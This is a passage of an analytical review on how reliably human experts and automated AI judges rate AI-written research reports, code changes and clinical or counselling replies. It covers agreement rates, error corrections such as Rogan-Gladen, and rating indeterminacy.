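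Averaging explains how the second pair of figures can be higher. Suppose that system A writes the better report on 60% of questions, and that the judge identifies the better report only 65% of the time, with errors that favour neither system. The judge will then prefer A's report in

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53

of comparisons. The errors shrink A's lead from 20 points to 6 but do not reverse it. With 100 questions, the judge would put A first about 73% of the time. With 1,000 questions, it would do so about 97% of the time.

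This works only if the errors favour neither system. If the judge also favours B's style, and this shifts 5% of all comparisons to B, A's share falls to 48% and adding questions makes the wrong ranking more likely. In generalizability theory, this bias is the interaction between system and judge.

Elicit, a commercial research assistant, seems to be a case of this. The experts ranked it fifth of the six systems, and the judge ranked it second:

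| System | Experts' rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| The Allen Institute's own system | 1 | 1 |
| A small model trained for the same task | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Six systems form 15 pairs, and the judge reversed the experts' order in four of them, three of which involve Elicit. Tau from these ranks is therefore (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. Without Elicit, only one of the ten remaining pairs is reversed, and tau rises to (9 − 1)/10, or 0.80. The published coefficients also rise without Elicit, from 0.40 to 0.70, and reach 1.00 where the experts agreed. The published 0.40 and 0.70 may be slightly lower than the values calculated here because they average separate results for the two sets of 100 questions.

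Experts often found Elicit's claims confusing. Hwang and colleagues suspect that they damaged its presentation by putting all the reports into one format to hide which system wrote each one. If that explains the low ratings, dropping Elicit would be reasonable, because its users never see the reformatted reports. But Hwang and colleagues singled out Elicit after seeing the disagreement, so the higher correlations without it are weaker evidence for the judge than if they had planned the exclusion. The original result isn't strong evidence either, since a random ranking of six systems would reach a tau of 0.47 or more about 14% of the time.

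Correlations across a few systems also barely distinguish good judges from poor ones. In *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three experts scored reports by four research agents on each of 50 tasks. The paper's automated judge, which compares each report with a reference report on criteria written for the task, agreed with experts on 71.3% of pairs, while a judge with a simple prompt agreed on only 58.9%. Yet the two judges' average scores for the four agents correlated almost equally well with the experts', at 0.995 and 0.989. Two of the agents were clearly stronger than the other two, so almost any judge that detected this difference would correlate highly with the experts.

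Within a task, the better judge's scores had an average correlation of only 0.60 with the experts' scores. This average excludes 13 of the 50 tasks, which Du and colleagues removed as unreliable because the experts' intraclass correlation on them was negative. With three raters and four reports per task, some negative values will occur by chance, so the 0.60 applies to the tasks on which these particular experts happened to agree better.

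Ranking more systems makes a rank correlation more informative about a judge, but it can still leave bias undetected. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five AI judges on 4,000 chatbot comparisons that people had voted on. Against the human ranking of nine systems, two judges had a tau of 0.889, two had 0.667, and one had only 0.167, reversing 15 of the 36 pairs. Even that lowest score was within the range expected from a judge with the same agreement rate and random errors, so the rank correlation could not show whether the judge favoured particular systems. The majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.778, below the two best single judges.

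Testing judges on single outputs can also mislead developers who are choosing a judge, if the outputs are artificial. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) includes two such tests, one with natural answers and one with answers that people had constructed to mislead the judges. The test with natural answers came closer to ordering the judges by how well they ranked systems.

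### Experts on their own subject

Hwang and colleagues used the smaller exercise with separate criteria to test whether raters disagree less when they know more about the topic. In the "near-expert" condition, four experts each picked five questions close to their field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five experts each wrote five questions about subjects they knew intimately, often from their own research.

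| Judge's score compared with | Near experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Rating of answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Rating of answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Rating of citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Rating of citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The judge agreed less with the deep experts' overall preferences, with the correlation falling from 0.50 to 0.25. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can stand in for a general researcher but not for a specialist. One explanation is that specialists expect more thorough support for claims because they know the literature a report should have cited.

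The evidence for this is weak. The two conditions produced 60 and 75 pairs, so the drop of 7.7 points is smaller than its standard error of about 8.4, even treating the pairs as independent. The conditions also used different questions, the fifth expert took part only in the second, and the system Falcon replaced Elicit. Only one expert judged each question, so it is unclear whether deep experts agree with each other. If they don't, an automated judge's agreement with them would fall even if it made no errors about the subject.

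In a follow-up, experts reconsidered 151 passages whose relevance they and the judge had assessed differently. They could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. In both conditions, they kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near experts switched more often, and deep experts more often called the difference subjective. This contrast between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004). However, the passages came from only 20 reports, and the experts often saw the judge's reasoning, which may have swayed them.

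The judge's score for answer recall matched near-experts' overall preferences only 25.0% of the time, but matched their ratings 58.3% of the time when they were asked about recall alone. The lower figure therefore arose mostly because recall did not decide which report they preferred, rather than because the judge was bad at assessing recall.

The experts and the judge still agreed poorly on citations at first because they had checked different claims. When 15 researchers checked the same claims as the judge, they agreed with it on 69% of claims and 75% of citations. In 85% of the disagreements about claims, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher thought had too little support. A consistent error like this is easier to correct than random disagreement, for example by making the judge's standard stricter.

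### Noise or different standards

The experts' overall preferences followed different criteria. An expert with the pseudonym FancyFox tended to prefer the reports they had rated highest for relevance and recall. Another, WoolyCat, gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. The importance of organisation, background and flow also varied between experts. Hwang and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the disagreement reflects each expert's own idea of a good report.

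Carelessness could produce some of the same pattern. Most experts contributed about 30 pairs to this analysis, and a correlation from 30 independent pairs has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so the experts' correlations would differ somewhat even if they all used the same weights. The follow-up on relevance suggests that both explanations are partly right, since some experts admitted a mistake by switching to the judge's answer and others called the difference subjective.

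What averaging can achieve depends on why experts disagree. Suppose report A covers more ground, report B has better citations, and 60% of experts prefer A. If the other 40% are mistaken, a majority of 25 experts will identify the better report about 85% of the time, and a larger panel will do so more often.

If instead the 40% care more about citations, the same panel will also choose A about 85% of the time, but B remains the better report for four readers in ten. Adding experts would only give a more precise estimate of how many readers prefer each report. Separate scores for coverage and citations would then be more useful than a single average, which loses information that a reader needs.

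Differences in raters' standards matter less when ranking systems, provided that the raters resemble the eventual users and each contributes to the scores of every system. A rater who values thorough citations will favour different systems from one who values broad coverage. With only five experts, these preferences may not balance out.

Only a second ranking of the same reports by the same experts could distinguish between the two explanations, and none of the studies of research reports discussed here includes one.

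### Agreement on other report benchmarks

Hwang and colleagues found 17 benchmarks for research-style reports, including their own. Twelve of them check the automated judge against human ratings. Among the benchmarks that collect overall preferences, the published agreement between experts ranges from 55% on ScholarQA-CS2 to 84% on ResearchQA. DeepResearchGym reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, which would correspond to about 93% agreement if experts chose between two options and preferred each equally often.

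ResearchQA's human evaluation compared three systems, while ScholarQA-CS2's compared six. Agreement on ScholarQA-CS2 rose by 18 points when only the best and worst systems were kept. The benchmarks also ask different questions and count the answers differently, so their agreement figures don't show that ResearchQA's experts are more careful.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected the largest of these sets of human verdicts. At least three of their 16 experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.428, and were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. Lv and colleagues had first removed reports with obvious errors and kept only the two best for each question, which should have lowered agreement by making the pairs closer in quality. But the experts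 had to pick a winner, so none of the disagreement came from ties. The 71.4% agreement is similar to the 72% to 75% estimated for ScholarQA-CS2 when both experts had a preference.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, had two specialists in the relevant field score each of 45 reports. When their scores were converted to pairwise preferences, the specialists agreed with each other 79% of the time. Five automated judges agreed with the specialists 68% of the time on average when given a simple prompt, and 84% when given detailed criteria and an expert's notes on what a good report on that topic should contain. Whether the judges then did better than a second specialist depends on the statistic. Their pairwise agreement was higher, but the correlation between their scores and the specialists' was lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.81 between the two specialists.

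| Study | What the experts did | Experts with each other | Automated judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Ranked three reports, ties allowed | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Du and colleagues | Scored reports by four agents | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| Lv and colleagues | Picked the better of two strong reports | 71.4% | not applicable |
| Han and colleagues | Scored reports in their own field | 79% | 84% |

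In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The automated judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time (confidence interval 54% to 80%) and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. It agreed with individual experts more often than they agreed with each other, but the study is too small to establish that the difference is real.

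Higher agreement rates usually come from narrower questions. *Deep-Reporter* (Ye, Xie et al., 2026) reports 89.5% agreement between two experts who checked records of AI agents' work for specified faults, such as an image that contradicts the text. People can agree about such faults and still disagree about which report is better.

### What a check against unreliable labels can show

Like Hardy's encoders, an automated judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, simply because its scores are less noisy. Comparing the judge with the average of several people's scores gives it a further advantage. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) compared its judge with the average of three annotators on short AI answers, and gives this as the likely reason the judge outperformed individual annotators.

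If the experts' errors are random and unrelated to the judge's, unreliable labels can still show which of two judges is better. But by the formula for GDPval's automated judge, a label error rate of p multiplies the measured gap between judges by 1 − 2p. For DeepResearch Bench, the experts' 68.4% agreement with each other implies a p of about 0.20 under the same assumptions, so a true gap of ten points would appear as about six. DeepResearch Bench reports 71.3% agreement with the experts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.9% for o4-mini. Even with 900 independent verdicts, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these figures don't show which judge is better.

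Excluding items on which experts disagree raises every automated judge's accuracy score, but it also removes the difficult reports. Consistency among the judges is also a poor guide to their accuracy. When Han and colleagues asked five judges to score separate dimensions instead of overall quality, their agreement with specialists rose from 68% to 77%, while the intraclass correlation between them fell from 0.48 to 0.37.

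A different problem, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, arises when an item has more than one defensible rating. Most studies force raters to choose a single answer, even if they consider both "adequate" and "inadequate" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, meaning all the answers the rater would accept.

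Their model has three parts. The first, θ, gives the share of raters who would hold each response set if they judged carefully. A matrix E then describes lapses of attention, and a matrix F describes how people choose when they find several answers acceptable. The distribution of forced choices is

O = F(Eθ)

Suppose raters make no mistakes, and 40% of them accept only "adequate", 20% accept only "inadequate", and 40% accept both. If a quarter of those who accept both choose "adequate" when forced to pick one, the ratings split evenly, although 80% of raters consider "adequate" acceptable. Forced choices alone cannot distinguish this population from one in which half the raters accept only "adequate" and half accept only "inadequate".

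The usual check on an automated judge, which counts how often it matches people's forced verdicts, can lead a developer to pick the worse judge. Suppose that 60 of 100 reports have one defensible verdict, while the other 40 could defensibly be called "adequate" or "inadequate". When forced to choose, people usually call those 40 "inadequate". Judge A is right on all 60 clear reports but calls the other 40 "adequate", so it matches people on 60. Judge B is right on only 45 of the clear reports but calls the other 40 "inadequate", so it matches people on 85. The check favours B, even though B gives 15 indefensible verdicts and A gives none.

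In experiments with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected with the usual check performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. None of the tasks tested long research reports. The effect might be larger for those, since a long report gives raters more to weigh differently, or smaller, if most raters settle on a firm overall impression.

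An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), used simulations to compare problems that affect the choice of an automated judge. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved that choice more than any other change tested. Adding a "maybe" option, for raters who found both answers reasonable, made one rating per item as useful as three without it. Random human errors usually did less damage than forced choices, because the errors affect the scores of all the judges being compared. When a report takes 15 minutes or more to read, adding an answer option takes far less work than adding two raters.

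Asking people whether they would accept a judge's scores can also make the check too easy. For *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read an automated judge's scores and reasoning on 254 criteria and marked each as reasonable or unreasonable. They approved 97.5% of the time, and their agreement with each other, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.95. But the 32 rejections were spread over 29 criteria, almost exactly as if the annotators had rejected scores at random. A kappa calculated from these counts would be below 0.1. The judge may have made hardly any mistakes, or the annotators may have approved whatever looked plausible. Adding some deliberately wrong scores would have shown whether the annotators could spot errors.

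## Code changes reviewed by project maintainers

Research reports lack a record of past verdicts, but open-source software projects record which proposed code changes their maintainers, the people who control the code, decided to merge (add to the main version). METR (2026) used this record to test how consistent such decisions are. It asked current maintainers to review human-written changes that their own projects had already merged, mixed with AI-written ones, without telling them who had written each. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the already-merged changes.

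### How the reviews worked

The study mainly tested whether AI code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would also satisfy a maintainer. Two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected, and the maintainers reviewed only 31 of them. They also reviewed a random half (47) of the merged human-written changes. For each change, they either accepted it or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable.

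Averaged over five AI models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score. METR then divided the acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose changes were accepted as often as the merged human ones would score 100%. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI changes passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 40% of those that passed.

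The changes were short for long-horizon work. The human-written ones averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in a smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025). In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of problems, but none of the changes that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. The reviewers had no human-written changes for comparison, so it was unclear how much good work they would have rejected.

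### What a second review of known work measures

Re-judging old work is a cheap test of reliability because the first verdict already exists. But the 32% that the maintainers rejected combines several causes:

- The reviewer may be a different person. Authors often revise a change until its reviewer is satisfied, so the merged version may suit that reviewer's taste better than anyone else's.
- The occasion is different, and even the original reviewer might have decided differently on another day.
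- Projects change their standards, so code that was acceptable when the project merged it may not be now.
- The maintainers had no automated checks. Normally they would see the results of the project's own tests and style checks, but here they knew only that the changes had passed a set of tests.
- They had to turn a graded quality into a yes or a no.

The last cause seems important. On average, the maintainers rated the merged changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated around 85% of them at 80% or higher. They rejected 32% of the changes but rated only about 15% below 80%, so they considered at least half of the changes they rejected nearly ready. In ordinary work, such a change might be merged after a small correction.

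Reviewers also often disagree in real projects. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) found that 15% to 37% of patch revisions in the OpenStack and Qt communities received both positive and negative scores. When the opposing scores were equally strong, the projects still merged the patch 71% of the time.

Reviewing only accepted work a second time shows how often a second review would reject it, but not how often a second review would accept rejected work. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS measured both in 2021 by sending 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, or 16% after allowing for decisions that a committee had marked as borderline. The second committee rejected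 50.6% of the papers that the first accepted and accepted 14.9% of those that the first rejected, with each committee counted in turn as the first.

METR's study has no equivalent of the 14.9%, because it did not resubmit human-written changes that the projects had rejected. The 68% therefore can't be converted into agreement beyond chance. If the maintainers would also have accepted 68% of the rejected changes, their decisions would be unrelated to the original ones. Their decisions were not random, since they accepted 68% of merged human changes and 40% of AI changes that passed the tests. Part of that difference could come from maintainers recognising an old change or the style of an AI.

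### Correcting with a human baseline

Suppose that a share π of the changes is truly mergeable, that maintainers wrongly reject a share f of these, and that they wrongly accept a share g of the rest. The observed acceptance rate is

a = π(1 − f) + (1 − π)g

and solving for π gives

π = (a − g) / (1 − f − g)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. Dividing by 0.68 is the special case where g is 0 and 1 − f is 0.68. It gives the right result if maintainers never accept a bad change, they wrongly reject good AI changes as often as merged human ones, and every merged human change is still good enough to merge.

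Suppose that 50 of 100 changes are mergeable. If maintainers accept 68% of the mergeable changes and none of the others, they accept 34, and dividing by 0.68 correctly gives 50. If they also accept a fifth of the unmergeable changes, they accept 44 in total, and dividing by 0.68 gives 65. The error is larger for a weak model. If only 10 of the 100 changes are mergeable, maintainers accept about 25 at the same rates, and dividing by 0.68 gives about 36.

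Dividing by the detection rate alone can move an estimate in the wrong direction. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the full formula to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 5.3% of participants. The test detects 94.1% of infections, so division alone would raise the estimate to 5.6%. But the test also gives a false positive for 3.1% of uninfected people, and correcting for both errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%.

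The table applies the formula to the AI changes that passed the tests, of which maintainers accepted about 40%. It holds the 68% fixed and varies the rate of wrongful acceptance.

| Bad changes wrongly accepted | Test-passing AI changes that are truly mergeable | Gap between test score and mergeable share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 24 points |
| 10% | 51% | 28 points |
| 20% | 41% | 34 points |
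| 30% | 25% | 43 points |

At a rate of about 21%, wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections would cancel out, and the uncorrected figure would be right.

The 31 changes that failed the tests give some indication of how often maintainers wrongly accept changes. They cover 27 problems, and METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change on only one of them. Even if the maintainer was wrong about that change, the rate of wrongful acceptance would be about 4%, and the mergeable share would be 56% instead of 58%. But METR did not pick these changes at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Faults are also probably more obvious in changes that fail a test than in changes that pass them all.

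The tests may well have been flawed in that case, as they were in many of the problems that OpenAI audited. The adjusted gap would shrink by about 2 points if maintainers would have accepted 4% of the changes that failed, and by about 12 points if they would have accepted 19%.

Maintainers may also reject good AI changes more often than good human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers, who were less willing to accept changes labelled as AI-written, even when all automated checks had passed. For changes that only reorganise existing code, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The maintainers in METR's study saw no labels but could sometimes have guessed which changes were AI-written. If they wrongly rejected 45% of mergeable AI changes instead of 32%, the mergeable share would be 72% and the gap would be only 16 points.

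*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines the same formula as a correction for automated judges. Error rates measured on one model's outputs apply to another's only if the judge makes the same errors on both. The correction also divides by 1 − f − g, so it becomes unstable when that value is small. With f = 0.32 and g = 0.20, the divisor is 0.48, and a 5-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 10 points in the corrected rate.

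Even without these problems, the 68% baseline is imprecise because it comes from only 47 reviews, which are compatible with a true rate between about 54% and 80%. METR reports a standard error of 2.7 points for the 24.2-point gap, but it treats the baseline as exact. Including the baseline's uncertainty raises the standard error to about 4.3 points. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance in which changes were selected, but neither standard error includes the uncertainty from using only four maintainers.

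Dividing by 0.68 is easier to justify as a comparison than as a correction. Maintainers accepted AI changes that passed the tests 58% as often as they accepted merged human changes. This comparison requires no assumptions about error rates, but it doesn't show how many of the AI changes deserved merging.

The baseline matters even more for a measure with a fixed cutoff, such as METR's estimate of the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. If the 8-minute estimate uses the uncorrected decisions, as METR's description suggests, it is probably too low, because even the human authors, with an acceptance rate of 68%, would not be far above the 50% cutoff.

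### What a second reviewer would add

Each change had one reviewer, and one maintainer judged all the changes for Sphinx and another all those for pytest. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The pytest gap may be larger because its maintainer was harsher or because the AI models wrote worse code for pytest, and the data cannot be used to separate these explanations. For scikit-learn, METR divided the changes between two maintainers at random, so a difference between their acceptance rates would show that one was more lenient. With only one rating per output, however, a reviewer's taste for a particular change cannot be separated from the change's quality.

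With one review per change, the results can't show whether maintainers differ only in leniency or share almost no judgment about which changes to accept. Suppose that both scikit-learn maintainers reviewed the same 50 changes, and that one accepted 35 and the other 25. If the first accepted all 25 that the second did, they would disagree on ten changes, and leniency would explain all ten. If they both accepted only 18 of the same changes, they would disagree on 24, with 17 accepted only by the first and 7 only by the second. Two people who accepted changes at random at these rates would overlap on about 17 or 18, so an overlap of 18 would indicate almost no shared judgment.

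Double reviews of the merged changes would also show whether dividing by 0.68 is justified. If every merged change is good but has a 32% chance of rejection from any maintainer, two maintainers would agree on only 56% of them, and the division would be a reasonable correction. If instead 32% of the merged changes no longer meet the project's standards and every maintainer can see this, two maintainers would always agree. There would then be no wrongful rejections to correct, and the mergeable share of test-passing AI changes would be the observed 40%, not 58%. A few dozen double reviews would be enough to distinguish these extremes.

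If both maintainers also reviewed the same AI changes, an analyst could estimate how often each one wrongly accepts a change without knowing which changes were good. Two yes-or-no verdicts per change give three independent proportions for the human changes and three for the AI changes. These six proportions are enough to solve for six unknowns, which are each maintainer's two error rates and the share of mergeable changes in each group. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter introduced this method for medical tests in 1980. It requires that the maintainers err independently of each other and that each one's error rates are the same for human and AI changes, so it would not detect a shared prejudice against AI code.

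An older study shows that several reviewers can agree well when the question is narrow. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018), five professional developers judged whether each of 189 machine-written bug fixes behaved the same way as the human fix. All five gave the same answer on 62.4% of fixes. Leaving out "I don't know" answers raises this to 82.0%, so about half of the splits came from uncertainty rather than opposing verdicts. The average kappa between pairs of developers was 0.69. Whether a project should merge a change is a broader question and depends more on taste.

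### Newer models and benchmarks

The five models in METR's study, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released in 2024 and 2025, so the 24-point gap is weak evidence about current systems. Benchmarks have changed too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken.

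For FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, maintainers write down in advance what would stop them from merging a change. Tests and language models grade each solution, and one that fails any of these blocking criteria scores zero. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each task's author checks for wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection by trying to get a deliberately bad solution to pass and a good but unusual one to fail.

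Fixed criteria are the same for every model, but another maintainer of the same project might have chosen different ones. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the October launch, 45.5%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's audits frequently found subtle problems in the merged versions. Some of the maintainers who rejected merged changes in METR's study may therefore have been right.

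## Clinical and counselling conversations rated by specialists

Specialists who rate an AI's advice to a patient never see what the patient does with it. Five studies from 2026 report intraclass correlations for specialists' ratings of AI work in medicine and counselling, ranging from −0.15 to 0.57 for a single rater's overall score. Much of that range comes from differences in what the specialists compared.

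### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental-health problems. Four models answered 90 messages each. The psychiatrists trained together on the rubric for 90 minutes, then scored the replies separately without knowing which model had written each one. They rated eight qualities from 1 to 5, where 5 was always the best score.

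| Quality | Average score: A / B / C | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 3.82 / 3.54 / 2.13 | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 / 3.96 / 4.78 | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 / 3.94 / 4.73 | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 4.28 / 3.78 / 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 4.19 / 3.65 / 2.94 | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 4.42 / 3.76 / 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.507 |
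| Practical next steps | 4.20 / 3.73 / 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 3.94 / 3.72 / 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Every single-rater value is below 0.40, the cutoff for poor reliability in a common guideline. The eight scales also overlap. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between the two.

The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics. Their scores lay on average 0.60 points from the mean for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, 0.57 points for replies about self-harm, and 0.46 points for replies to people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD has a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.26 points, so it could be very small. Jafari and colleagues don't report the ICC for each topic. If replies about suicide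 also differ more in quality, their ICC could be as high as for the other topics.

### Different standards or random error

Systematic disagreement, unlike random error, would remain if the same raters read the replies again. It can come from differences in how strict the raters are or in what they value.

The boundaries scale measures whether a reply makes clear what an AI can't do and when to see a professional. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the replies a 2, while Psychiatrist A used scores of 3, 4 and 5. In an interview after the ratings, C explained that a high score required the reply to state that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

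Much of this disagreement is a difference in strictness. C gave a 2 to nearly everything, including 96% of the cases where A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues take the 96% as evidence of fundamentally different standards, but it would be about 92% even if C's scores were unrelated to A's.

The psychiatrists' rankings of the replies on boundaries agreed weakly, with a slightly positive ICC (confidence interval 0.051 to 0.123). Krippendorff's alpha for the same scores was −0.203, and the study concludes the opposite, that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha. If psychiatrist A gave every reply a 4 and psychiatrist C gave every reply a 2, their alpha would be close to −1, although neither had ranked any reply above another.

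The interviews suggest that the psychiatrists also valued different things. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make the person close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context and how little an AI knows about the person's circumstances. All three positions are defensible, and more training on the rubric would not necessarily make the psychiatrists agree.

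The psychiatrists explained their scores afterwards, so they may have described a more consistent approach than they actually used. Each also rated each reply only once, so the study can't separate stable standards from the variation that would appear if the same psychiatrist rated a reply again. Jafari and colleagues describe C as seeing the most potential harm, but C gave the highest scores on both harm scales, where a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Either C saw the least harm or C read the scales backwards by mistake, in which case the scores don't reflect C's clinical philosophy.

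The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement about boundaries. It reserves a 2 for replies that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 for replies that state their role clearly and recommend professional care when it is needed. A reply that recommends a doctor and doesn't overstep, but has no disclaimer about being from an AI, fits neither description. A and C would probably give the same answers to two yes-or-no questions, one about the disclaimer and one about the recommendation, but they would still disagree about how much each answer should count.

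Physicians wrote narrow criteria of this kind for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. For 34 recurring criteria, several physicians checked whether AI responses met them, and their verdicts still differed. In most of the benchmark's seven themes, the automated judge, GPT-4.1, matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. As with Hardy's encoders, this may mean only that the model's verdicts were less noisy.

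### What the average of different standards means

The average of A's 4 and C's 2 is 3, but neither psychiatrist thinks the reply fits the rubric's definition of a 3, which is a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still slightly too directive.

A larger panel would not help. Suppose that half of 100 psychiatrists share A's standard and half share C's. Their average would again be 3, with a standard error of 0.1 points, so another panel with the same mixture would get almost the same result. If 70% of the panel shared A's standard, the average would be 3.4. The score is precise, but it depends on whom the developer invited, and possibly no psychiatrist would give it.

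With a pass mark of 3.5, A would accept the reply and C would reject it, so the panel's verdict would depend on who was on it. If the psychiatrists also value different things, the ranking of the replies would depend on the panel's members too. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before rating, so that developers can keep the scores for each approach separate.

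All three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and three people are too few to show how common each approach is. The study is better evidence that such differences exist than of how large they are across the profession.

### Reliability that comes from comparing AI with people

*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reliability for written advice about diabetes. Six senior British clinicians answered questions about 12 invented patients with real glucose readings, and a system built on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. Each of the 288 answers received ratings from three of the clinicians, none of whom had written it. For overall quality, the ICC was 0.272 for a single clinician's rating and 0.529 for the average of three.

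The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the second figure from the first:

3 × 0.272 / (1 + 2 × 0.272) = 0.529

The match is exact because both coefficients come from the same variance components. It confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the clinicians erred independently.

The pooled ICC of 0.272 is also a poor measure of how well the clinicians could tell one AI answer from another. The ICC was 0.154 for the AI's answers alone and 0.045 for the clinicians' answers alone. The pooled figure is higher because the AI's answers scored 0.78 points higher on average than the clinicians', so combining the two sets widens the range of quality.

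The published averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate how much this gap contributes to the ICC. When half the answers come from each source, a gap of d adds (d/2)² to the variance. For overall quality, the gap adds 0.153 to a total variance of about 0.72, so it would produce an ICC of 0.21 even if the clinicians agreed about nothing else. This assumes that the standard deviations describe individual ratings.

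| Quality | ICC, one clinician | ICC from the AI–clinician gap alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Adherence to guidelines | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Clarity | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Personalisation | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Practical next steps | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Empathy | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Overall | 0.27 | 0.21 |

For clinical accuracy, the gap between the AI's answers and those of the specialists' colleagues explains all of the agreement. The ratings show no sign that the specialists agreed about which of the AI's answers were more accurate, or which of their colleagues' were. They agreed more about empathy than about accuracy, though one might expect the reverse.

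The clinicians also correctly identified who had written an answer in 81% of ratings, perhaps because the AI's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73. Some of the gap could therefore reflect attitudes to AI or to its style. Guo and colleagues found no significant link between an answer's length and its overall score.

The confidence interval for the gap, 0.69 to 0.87 points, is probably too narrow for predicting how other clinicians would score. The statistical model accounts for how strict or lenient each rater is overall, but not for whether a rater particularly likes AI answers. With six raters, this interaction between system and rater could add more uncertainty than sampling error in the 864 ratings.

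### Complete counselling sessions

Specialists don't necessarily agree more when they read a whole conversation than when they read one reply, even though they have more evidence. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts rated 18 sessions in Japanese between an AI counsellor and an AI client. Each session had ten exchanges after the client's opening message and received eight to ten ratings.

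The scales came from motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change. The ICC for a single expert's ratings was 0.20 for both empathy and encouraging talk about change, 0.25 for overall quality and 0.26 for partnership. It was only 0.03 for softening "sustain talk", the client's arguments for staying the same.

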